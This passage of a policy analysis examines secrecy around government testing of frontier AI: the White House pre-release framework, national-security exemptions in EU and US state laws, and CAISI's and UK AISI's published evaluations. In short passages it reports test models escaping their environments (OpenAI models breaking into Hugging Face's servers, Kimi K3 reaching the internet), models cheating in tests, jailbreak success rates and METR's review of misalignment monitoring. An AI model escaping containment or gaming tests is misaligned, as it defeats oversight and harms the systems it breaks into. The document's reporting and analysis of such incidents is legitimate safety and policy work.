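On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). The group sued on 1 September. It told the court that the National Cyber Director's office had replied without committing to a date (Protect Democracy, 2026).

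In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold. The group argued that the framework was unclassified, citing the official who had told reporters so in August but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It also argued that the records would be out of date within weeks because developers release new models so often.

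The 132 pages that arrived by mid-September were almost entirely blacked out. Marcus could learn almost nothing from them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. The visible text contained no information about any model's abilities.

That month Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. On 30 October the administration nevertheless declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and the index that came with it. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page:

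- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The government invoked the FOIA exemption for national security for the framework itself. That exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The text may refer to the NSA's secret threshold, or officials may have classified it later, but neither possibility easily explains why the government couldn't black out the sensitive lines and release the rest. The government also invoked the exemption that protects internal deliberations, among other things, which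 seems ill-suited to a finished text that officials had already gone through with outside companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

### How companies become trusted partners

The order gives partners early access to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it sets no rules for choosing them. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the possible users of covered models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

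The index of withheld records gives the best indication of how partners are selected. The government said it withheld the 28 messages because the partners come from confidential customer lists that the National Cyber Director's office received for national security purposes. So it seems that a developer proposes some of its own customers and officials tell it which ones may have the model. The index does not show what standard the officials apply.

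The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework, under rules that were either unwritten or that nobody has mentioned. The index may use "covered model" loosely, but if it uses the term as the order does, the NSA's director had also found at least one unreleased model to be over the secret threshold. That would reveal a little about capability.

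The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. In its hypothetical example, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election, refuse it to the Democratic National Committee, and keep both decisions secret. Outsiders can't currently check for this. Publishing the criteria for access wouldn't be enough, because outsiders would also need to know who had received it.

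### The reasons for secrecy, and the replies

The administration has offered little public argument for keeping the framework private. In the October letter, the government cited damage to national security, the companies' commercial confidentiality and the privacy of its own deliberations. There is a decent case for some of this secrecy. A developer that knew the NSA's threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and a list of partners would show attackers who has the strongest defensive tools and who doesn't. But these reasons don't obviously justify withholding how long a review lasts, which agencies take part, or what a company promises when it joins.

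Critics with quite different politics have objected. Nolan quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who dislikes heavy regulation, called the arrangement "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge so that people could see and question its decisions. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that independent scholars can't verify a hidden process and have to trust the White House and the companies about the results.

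Critics also asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework's text, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right backed the letter, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. A month later, two Democratic senators wrote to officials about the industry's influence on the framework, Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

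Protect Democracy makes the most concrete argument about safety in its complaint. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis. People working on fixes could read both, but they couldn't find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of behaviour. Some may be solving a problem that officials already test for, or relying on a government check that doesn't exist.

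Publishing the framework would tell outsiders roughly how early officials get models and which kinds they examine, without revealing how capable any particular model is. Outsiders need to know the timing and the kinds of model to correct for the government's lead, and the order and the leaks have already made much of this public, as the table shows. The largest gaps are the test, the pass mark and which models are under review.

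| Material | Status after the letter of 30 October 2026 | What outsiders know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 and the main text of NSPM-11 | Public | Everything in them |
| Annex to NSPM-11 | Classified | That it was due by 3 September |
| The NSA's hacking benchmark and threshold | Classified | That they exist, and who decides |
| Which models are covered | Unpublished | Closed models only, according to press sources |
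| Text of the White House framework | Unpublished; the government now claims the national-security exemption | An outline from people briefed on it |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld on national-security and commercial grounds | That they come from developers' customer lists |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Unpublished, if they exist in writing | The general purpose stated in the order |
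| CAISI's agreements | Public in summary | The companies, the aims and the number of evaluations |

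## National-security exemptions in AI laws

The White House framework is voluntary, but several laws require developers to publish or report facts about their models. Most of these laws treat defence and intelligence differently from other uses. How much information this hides depends on whether a law exempts certain uses of a model or the model itself.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a commercially available chatbot to sort intercepted emails. If the law exempts only that use, the agency can keep the emails and its use of the chatbot secret, but the developer still has to publish whatever the law requires about the chatbot, so outsiders can know how capable it is. If the law exempts the model, the developer need not publish anything about it. A hidden use may matter a great deal to the people whose emails the agency reads, but a hidden model is much more likely to make outsiders underestimate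 the best AI.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems", such as a bank's tool for screening loan applicants, separately from "general-purpose AI models", which many systems can run on. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers both modified and unmodified systems, and applies to private contractors as well as agencies.

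*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the clause. If a police force borrows a spy agency's system for ordinary police work, the Act applies to that work. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start. But an army's military use of a civilian system is exempt.

Article 2(3) doesn't mention general-purpose models, although the Act treats them separately elsewhere. In INNOQ's *Article 2*, the Act applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" as well as companies that supply systems. In the European Commission's summary, *Scope and objectives*, the exemption for research before release covers "an AI system or model", while the military exemption covers only "AI systems". The natural reading is that legislators could have exempted models for national security but didn't. On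 that reading, a developer that sells a model in the EU would keep its duties for that model even if half its customers were militaries.

However, the same article provides that the Act shall not "in any event" affect the member states' powers over national security. A government could argue that requiring a company to document a model built for its intelligence service would affect those powers. No court seems to have settled the point.

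Even where the duties apply, most of the information goes to officials. Developers must keep technical documentation, including details of how they built the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. According to the Commission's filing instructions, developers of the most powerful models also file notifications and reports of serious incidents, and those that have signed the EU's code of practice file a safety framework and a report on each model. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but that summary contains little information about what a model can do.

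The European Commission may hear of a large model before the public does, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The exemption clearly removes the agency's system from outside view. The EU's public database of high-risk systems will not list it, and nobody outside the national government has to assess it.

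### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with more members than the EU, adopted an AI convention in 2024 with a wider exemption. Under Article 3(2), a government need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". "Related to" covers much more than the AI Act's "exclusively". The activities must still respect international law, human rights and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether, and Article 3(3) excludes most research on systems not yet available for use.

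The convention regulates activities rather than products. Its explanatory report lists design, fine-tuning, testing, supply and operation among those activities (Council of Europe, 2024). So a government that had a company retrain a public model for espionage could treat both the retraining and the tests as exempt.

*The AI Convention*, an article in the trade publication SecurityWeek, complained of "the usual exclusions and exemptions necessary to satisfy multiple nations". These exemptions probably keep little information about AI capability from the public, because even where the convention applies, it requires governments to have suitable transparency measures but doesn't require them to publish what any model can do. The AI Act will be the main law implementing the convention in the EU, according to the proposal reproduced by EU Monitor.

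### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states require public reports on the most powerful models, so their laws are more useful to outsiders than the European ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

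*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of California's law in ETO AGORA's public archive of AI legislation, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it "deploys" a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe how far outside testers were involved. The law does not require developers to publish benchmark scores.

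Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A developer can therefore give CAISI or the NSA an unreleased model for testing without publishing anything.

If the agency starts using the model for its own work, however, the developer has deployed it and owes a public report. The same seems to hold for trusted partners. A bank that finds and patches flaws in its own software with an unreleased model is presumably using the model for its own work, not evaluating it. Under the state laws, the public could therefore learn of a restricted model weeks before it goes on sale, although a developer might avoid this by calling the partners' access an evaluation.

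None of the three laws has a general national-security exemption, but all three exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. So a developer does not have to assess what might happen if the NSA lawfully used its model to attack a foreign network. The developer would still have to consider whether someone could steal the NSA's copy or the model could escape its operators' control, because neither is a lawful government activity.

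Developers may also redact parts of their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their in-house use of frontier models. The public can't get these summaries through records requests. A few state officials may therefore learn something about developers' most advanced internal models that voters and outside researchers don't.

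The comparison of the laws is based on the California text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
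| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives the confidential filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Gives way to a conflicting federal contract | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |
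| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

California's AI law does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore add a secrecy term to a purchase contract and release the developer from publishing the information it covers, even if that information was not classified.

The laws also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with a secret government customer can keep quiet about it, but could break the law by falsely claiming that its public model is the most dangerous one it has supplied to anyone. The developer is like Milgrom's salesman, who can withhold information but can't lie, except that outsiders often can't tell whether the developer has anything to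 withhold.

### One company, three models

A large Californian company might sell a frontier model in Europe and the United States, and its customers might include a French or American intelligence agency.

If the agency buys the same version as everyone else, the exemptions hide only how the agency uses the model. The company still documents the model for the AI Office and publishes its report under California law, and outsiders can test the model themselves.

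Next, the company makes the agency a copy with fewer safeguards. If the agency is French, the AI Act exempts the system it builds around the copy. The company's duties for the model probably continue, because the Commission's guidelines treat a model that its developer later changes as the same model. But it isn't clear whether the company would have to report separately on what the copy can do. If the copy goes only to the NSA, the company hasn't placed it on the EU market, so European rules would apply only to the version sold in Europe.

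California requires a company to issue a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and the company's own safety framework describes how it decides what is substantial. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests changes the model itself, but switching off a separate filter may not. A company whose public and restricted versions differ only in their filters could therefore argue that one report covers both. Outsiders would then know how capable the model is in most fields, but might learn little about its hacking or biology skills without the filters.

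The third possibility is a model that the company builds for the agency alone. If the agency is French, the system is exempt, but it is unclear whether the model is too. Selling it to a single customer might count as placing it on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. France could argue that its national-security powers override the duty. Even if France lost, the documents would go to the AI Office, not to the public.

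A company whose only customer is the NSA still "deploys" a model under California's law when it delivers the model for use. It would have to publish a report unless the contract forbade one, and it could redact much of that report. From January 2027, laws in New York and Illinois could make such a model harder to hide, because a secrecy clause in a federal contract won't by itself excuse the company from them. Even a heavily redacted report would reveal that the company had a model nobody else could buy. The company could still argue that federal law overrides the state reporting duty, particularly if the model's existence were classified.

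These laws would not help outsiders learn about a model that the NSA trained itself. The New York and Illinois laws define a developer as a person, company or other "nongovernmental organization". California's law has no such definition, but states generally can't regulate how a federal agency does its work. Outsiders would therefore learn the least from the law about a model that only an agency has, and they would have no public counterpart to test.

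### US federal rules

Federal rules mostly govern how agencies use AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in April 2025, requires civilian agencies to manage the risks of their AI and publish a yearly inventory of how they use it. It does not cover AI that is part of a national security system (a government information system used for intelligence, military or similarly sensitive work). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies also don't have to publish inventories.

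That makes government surveillance considerably harder to follow, but it only slightly hinders attempts to measure frontier AI capabilities. An inventory entry typically describes a task, such as summarising documents, and gives little idea of how good the model is at anything else. If the NSA did publish an inventory, it might reveal that the agency had an unreleased model, but probably not how well the model scored.

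Section 6603 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies to commercial models inside classified networks "to the greatest extent possible". The agencies' chief AI officer must also set standards for testing models, including benchmarks for safety, accuracy and lawfulness, and standards for the secure computers used to test them before purchase. The section does not require anyone to publish the results.

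That clause refers to models "generally available to the public", so Congress was evidently concerned with agencies using ordinary models in secret. This is some evidence that such use was common enough to need rules. We can't tell from it whether the agencies also had better models.

The rules for how agencies use AI have become less visible. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security came with a published framework that listed prohibited uses, uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum precautions. Outsiders therefore knew roughly what agencies could not do with a model, even if they didn't know which model it was. EPIC points out that NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum without supplying a similar framework.

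Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers national security, is one of two exemptions that cover much of what an outsider would want to know about a model. The government invoked it for the White House framework, and courts usually defer to an agency's judgment about what disclosure would damage. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer would itself reveal a secret, so someone who asked the NSA for its tests of an unannounced model might not learn whether the model existed.

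Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to claim. Information now qualifies if a company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, and the company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. A developer's own scores for an unreleased model would probably qualify.

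CAISI's scores are a harder case. The government produced them rather than obtaining them from the developer, but officials could argue that publishing them would reveal something about the model that the developer had shared in confidence. That argument weakens once the model is on sale and anyone can run similar tests, so the legal case for keeping unclassified results secret should often fade within months. Classification, however, is not tied to a product's release.

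### Britain

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 protects its security agencies more completely. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, are not public authorities under the act, so nobody can use it to request their records. Section 23 also exempts information held elsewhere in government if it came from these agencies or relates to them. Officials can withhold this information without showing that its release would cause harm or weighing the public interest. Section 24 exempts other information if withholding it is necessary for national security, but officials must weigh the public interest.

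UK AISI is part of an ordinary government department, so people can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. If it tests a model alone, officials need a reason to withhold the result, such as national security or the developer's commercial interests. If GCHQ supplied the result, section 23 exempts it even if releasing it would do no harm. Joint testing could therefore make a finding permanently hard to get when it could otherwise have been released. The act covers public bodies' records and does not stop a developer from publishing its own account of the same model.

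### Reasons for the exemptions, and objections to them

The EU exempts national security from the AI Act mainly because the EU treaty makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble adds that international law already governs military activity. American states face a similar limit on their power to regulate federal agencies. These are good reasons for a legislature not to regulate a spy agency, but they don't show that publishing facts about the agency's supplier would do any damage.

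California's legislature gave a reason based on harm, writing that incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' complaints might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is plausible for a description of an unpatched flaw but less convincing for a whole file, since officials could release the harmless parts.

The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes, and governments in the Council later added an exclusion for national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022) proposed different wording to keep the act's scope in line with fundamental rights. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, a later book chapter, examines what the exemptions mean for those rights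 and for legal accountability.

*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the final clause contradicts earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law applied when Britain made phone companies hand customers' data to its intelligence agencies. On similar reasoning, the EU could regulate a private AI developer even when its customer is a spy agency. The court might well treat the AI Act differently because the Act explicitly excludes national security, but the ruling supports reading that exclusion narrowly.

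Most of these objections concern what agencies do to people. For anyone trying to judge AI capability, a more serious weakness is that developers decide for themselves what to redact from their public reports. A state attorney general can sue over a report that breaks the rules, but must first suspect a problem. Illinois will partly fix this in 2028, when developers must let independent auditors read the unredacted versions. Developers may require auditors to read them on company premises without taking notes, and an auditor without a security clearance still couldn't read anything classified.

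## What government testers have published, and what Congress and researchers can see

No AI law in Europe or the American states requires CAISI, the NSA or UK AISI to publish what they learn from testing a model. Outsiders see only what the testers choose to release or are allowed to. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop releasing its findings. Comparing what CAISI published before and after that month gives a rough idea of how much such an order hides.

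### CAISI's reports before and after June 2026

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026 but had published only a few. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credited the centre with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations", which confuses tests completed with reports released. The table lists the reports on particular models, beginning in 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute.

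| Released | Model | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version), with UK AISI | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | o1, with UK AISI | OpenAI, US |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China |
| After tests in November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| *9 June 2026* | *Press report of the order to stop* | |
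| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Moonshot AI, China |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China |

The count may be slightly low, because NIST's running list of CAISI's work omits at least one report, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The five reports before June cover seven models. If each model counts as one evaluation, CAISI had published fewer than one in five of its evaluations. The share rises to about a quarter if the American models that CAISI ran for comparison also count. CAISI tested four of these for its September 2025 DeepSeek report, including GPT-5 and Opus 4.

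American models stopped being the main subject of these reports 18 months before the reported order. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI did. It also kept testing unreleased American models, but the results stayed within the government and the companies.

The reported order was only for a pause. According to Gizmodo, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave it. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so officials would still learn about new models without telling the public anything.

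The publication record alone would not have revealed a pause. CAISI released nothing about a particular model for eleven weeks, from 1 May to 17 July, but it had earlier gone nine months without releasing such a report. The pause, if it was ever total, was also short. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the news of the order. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The results came out two weeks before the executive order's deadline for the new testing scheme. CAISI published two more reports by mid-September, a faster rate than before the order.

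So by mid-July the halt did not apply to Chinese models that anyone can download. Officials may have lifted it, made an exception, or meant it only for American models from the start. If it still applies to American models, it forbids something CAISI had already stopped doing.

The Commerce Department also removed its web page about the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. The link led instead to CAISI's general site, which left out the details of the agreements. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* noted that the removal didn't necessarily mean the testing had ended.

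In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the centre's name changed from CAISI to CAISSI. Its mandate is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Officials could publish unclassified results, but the mandate doesn't require them to.

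Much of what the centre does publish is about methods. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* has posts on how models cheat in tests and on competitions to attack AI systems. In November 2026 the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. Such guidance helps outsiders run better tests, but only on models they can access.

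### What the July reports revealed about American models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models include some information about American ones, because CAISI uses American models for comparison. The clearest example is NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), whose appendix gives the government's scores for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted hacking model. In one test, ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and must build the most powerful attack it can from each. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available marks, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, and 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

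Five weeks after the reported halt, CAISI published a direct measurement of how far a restricted model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of public models at hacking. CAISI had turned off the American models' "system-level safeguards", such as filters that block queries, which ordinary customers can't turn off. The models' training to refuse requests was still in place, so a copy without that training might score higher. Mythos Preview was three months old by then, and Anthropic had already put a model of the same class, with safeguards, on general sale. The report therefore showed how capable restricted models were in the spring rather than in July.

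NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, on 23 July, was less specific about American models. Moonshot had released K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to let people download it by the 27th, so outsiders learned from the assessment roughly how well K3 could hack a few days before they could run it on their own machines.

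The institutes gave K3 two main tests. On ExploitBench, it scored 32% but did not achieve the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 cases. The most capable models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step path to the attacker's goal that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the path in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

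The text gives an average for those American models without naming them, so a reader can't tell how good the best one is. If there were two, one might have finished all 32 steps every time while the other averaged 25, or both might have averaged close to 28.5. It's also unclear whether the average includes any model that the public couldn't buy.

The network had no defenders and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so finishing it suggests that K3 could attack a small, badly protected company, not a bank. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Small differences between scores deserve little weight, since the institutes gave GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench in this evaluation, while CAISI's report from the previous week gave it 21.4%.

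CAISI also estimates how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the lag was about eight months, based on a chart comparing the best *publicly released* models from each country. If US agencies were using a model two months before the public, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about ten months behind what those agencies had, and the eight-month figure would understate the gap between China and the best American AI.

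### What the public lost

The halt seems to have ended little of what CAISI had recently been publishing. The public's larger loss began before the halt, because CAISI had tested dozens of models, some of them unreleased, but had published no report about an American one since December 2024.

The GLM-5.2 assessment illustrates what such reports could have added. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and found it well below even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai couldn't have trained its model on the questions, because CAISI had never released them. American developers also report their own scores, mostly on tests whose questions are public, and a government tester with private questions could check those claims.

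Outsiders least need the government's help to test the Chinese models that anyone can download. Twelve days after CAISI's report on GLM-5.3, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own study of the same model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They have an obvious interest in a competitor's safeguards looking weak, but anyone who doubts the figure can download GLM-5.3 and test it. Outsiders can't check unreleased American models this way, and CAISI publishes no results for them.

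### Britain's institute as a substitute

UK AISI has been more open about American models, including restricted ones. It published results for Mythos by name alongside those for GPT-5.5, as the Korean technology outlet Digital Today reported. In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, which it again named, and included results from internal tests it ran in 2025.

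CAISI and the British institute test many of the same models for similar dangers. If one of them can publish a restricted model's scores without evident harm, the case for the other keeping all such scores secret is weaker. For some models, Americans could also get a government's measurements from the British institute, so while that lasted, CAISI's silence kept less from the public than it seemed to.

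But UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, but according to Kelly, similar American bodies got the model. The testers with early access to that model were therefore the ones that don't publish. *City AM*, a London newspaper, reported the same month that the White House had asked for US agencies to test new models first.

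Letting CAISI test first need not exclude UK AISI. If UK AISI gets a model two weeks after CAISI but before its release, the public can have a named result around the time of release. The delay does more harm if it pushes the British tests past the release, since outsiders would then have to judge the model without those results in its first weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, and suggested that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy. That looks right so far, since UK AISI seems to have tested Mythos 5.2.

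### What members of Congress can find out

Two members of Congress from different parties wrote to the administration about CAISI's silence, and both relied on newspapers to learn of it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's part in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help every other researcher and that CAISI had become a trusted partner of the leading companies.

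Budd cited two evaluations of DeepSeek's models as evidence that publishing was worthwhile. The September 2025 evaluation exposed security flaws, and knowing about them could help American businesses avoid unsafe models. The May 2026 evaluation showed how Chinese models compared with American ones. CAISI resumed publishing reports on Chinese models three weeks after Budd's letter. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

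In a letter dated 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Commerce Secretary why officials had blocked CAISI's reports, why CAISI had taken down the page about the testing agreements, and why it had lost two directors since April (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). One of the directors, Collin Burns, lasted four days. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September.

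Khanna's main complaint, narrower than Budd's, was that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI's own reports support his complaint. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had covered censorship, but its long report on GLM-5.2, which has chapters on general ability, hacking, security and safeguards, has none on censorship. Readers of the newer report can still judge how capable GLM-5.2 is, so the omission matters more for understanding propaganda than for estimating how capable the best AI is.

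Khanna also mentioned that K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet in August. He learned this from a security company's blog and a *Wired* article. So a senior member of a committee on competition with China got important news about a Chinese model from private researchers, who could report it because they could run the model themselves.

A letter from a single member of Congress doesn't compel anyone to answer, and members of the minority party generally can't issue subpoenas. Members can learn much more from classified briefings. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and members can receive secret information without the security clearances their staff need. But testing a company's model may not count as an intelligence activity. The NSA might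 describe it as cybersecurity work.

The choice of tester also affects which members of Congress can question the testers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the Senate's commerce committee and the House's science committee oversee it, mostly in public. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, often in private. The June order gave the NSA the leading role in testing, which moved part of the evidence from committees that write much of the law on commercial technology to committees that deal mainly with spying and defence.

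Briefings also do little for public debate, even if they help the members who attend judge AI well. Suppose the NSA told the intelligence committees that an unreleased model could break into most hospital networks. A senator who heard this could vote for mandatory testing but couldn't tell voters, or most colleagues, why. Members also hear the agency's own account, and few can bring in an independent expert to question it.

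### Researchers who see the evidence but can't publish all of it

Some outside researchers now see more evidence of what frontier AI can do than most members of Congress, because companies have given them access under contract. These researchers can compare the public evidence with the private, which offers a direct way to measure how secrecy affects people's judgment.

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. This review is separate from METR's work on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's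 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

After reading some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A critic of secrecy would expect a change in that direction, but METR did not change its best guess about the overall danger or about how capable the models were. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion about the danger while giving the monitoring too much credit for keeping it down. That mistake would become dangerous once the models improved, because the reader would expect the monitoring to go on working.

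This is one review of one company, and no government kept the examples secret. It is still better evidence than an argument from first principles, because someone read both versions.

Outside researchers' contracts with AI companies determine what they can publish. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

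Those terms are better for the public than what is known of CAISI's arrangements, because readers of a redacted report at least learn that an evaluation took place and what the evaluator concluded. Redactions are also easier to notice than delays. If a company released a new model every two months and an evaluator's reports came out three months late, readers would always be learning about a model the company had already replaced.

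### Nuclear tests, where the law hides the result

Most test results are secret only if somebody decides to keep them secret, but a test of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon can produce results that are secret automatically. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. If a model worked out a secret feature of a bomb during a test, the transcript and a detailed explanation of why the answer was right would both be secret at once.

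Since April 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, to test its models for nuclear risks. In its technical report for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the company said it doesn't publish the results. It doesn't see most of them either, because the agency gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance". By contrast, Anthropic can run its own hacking tests and publish the scores.

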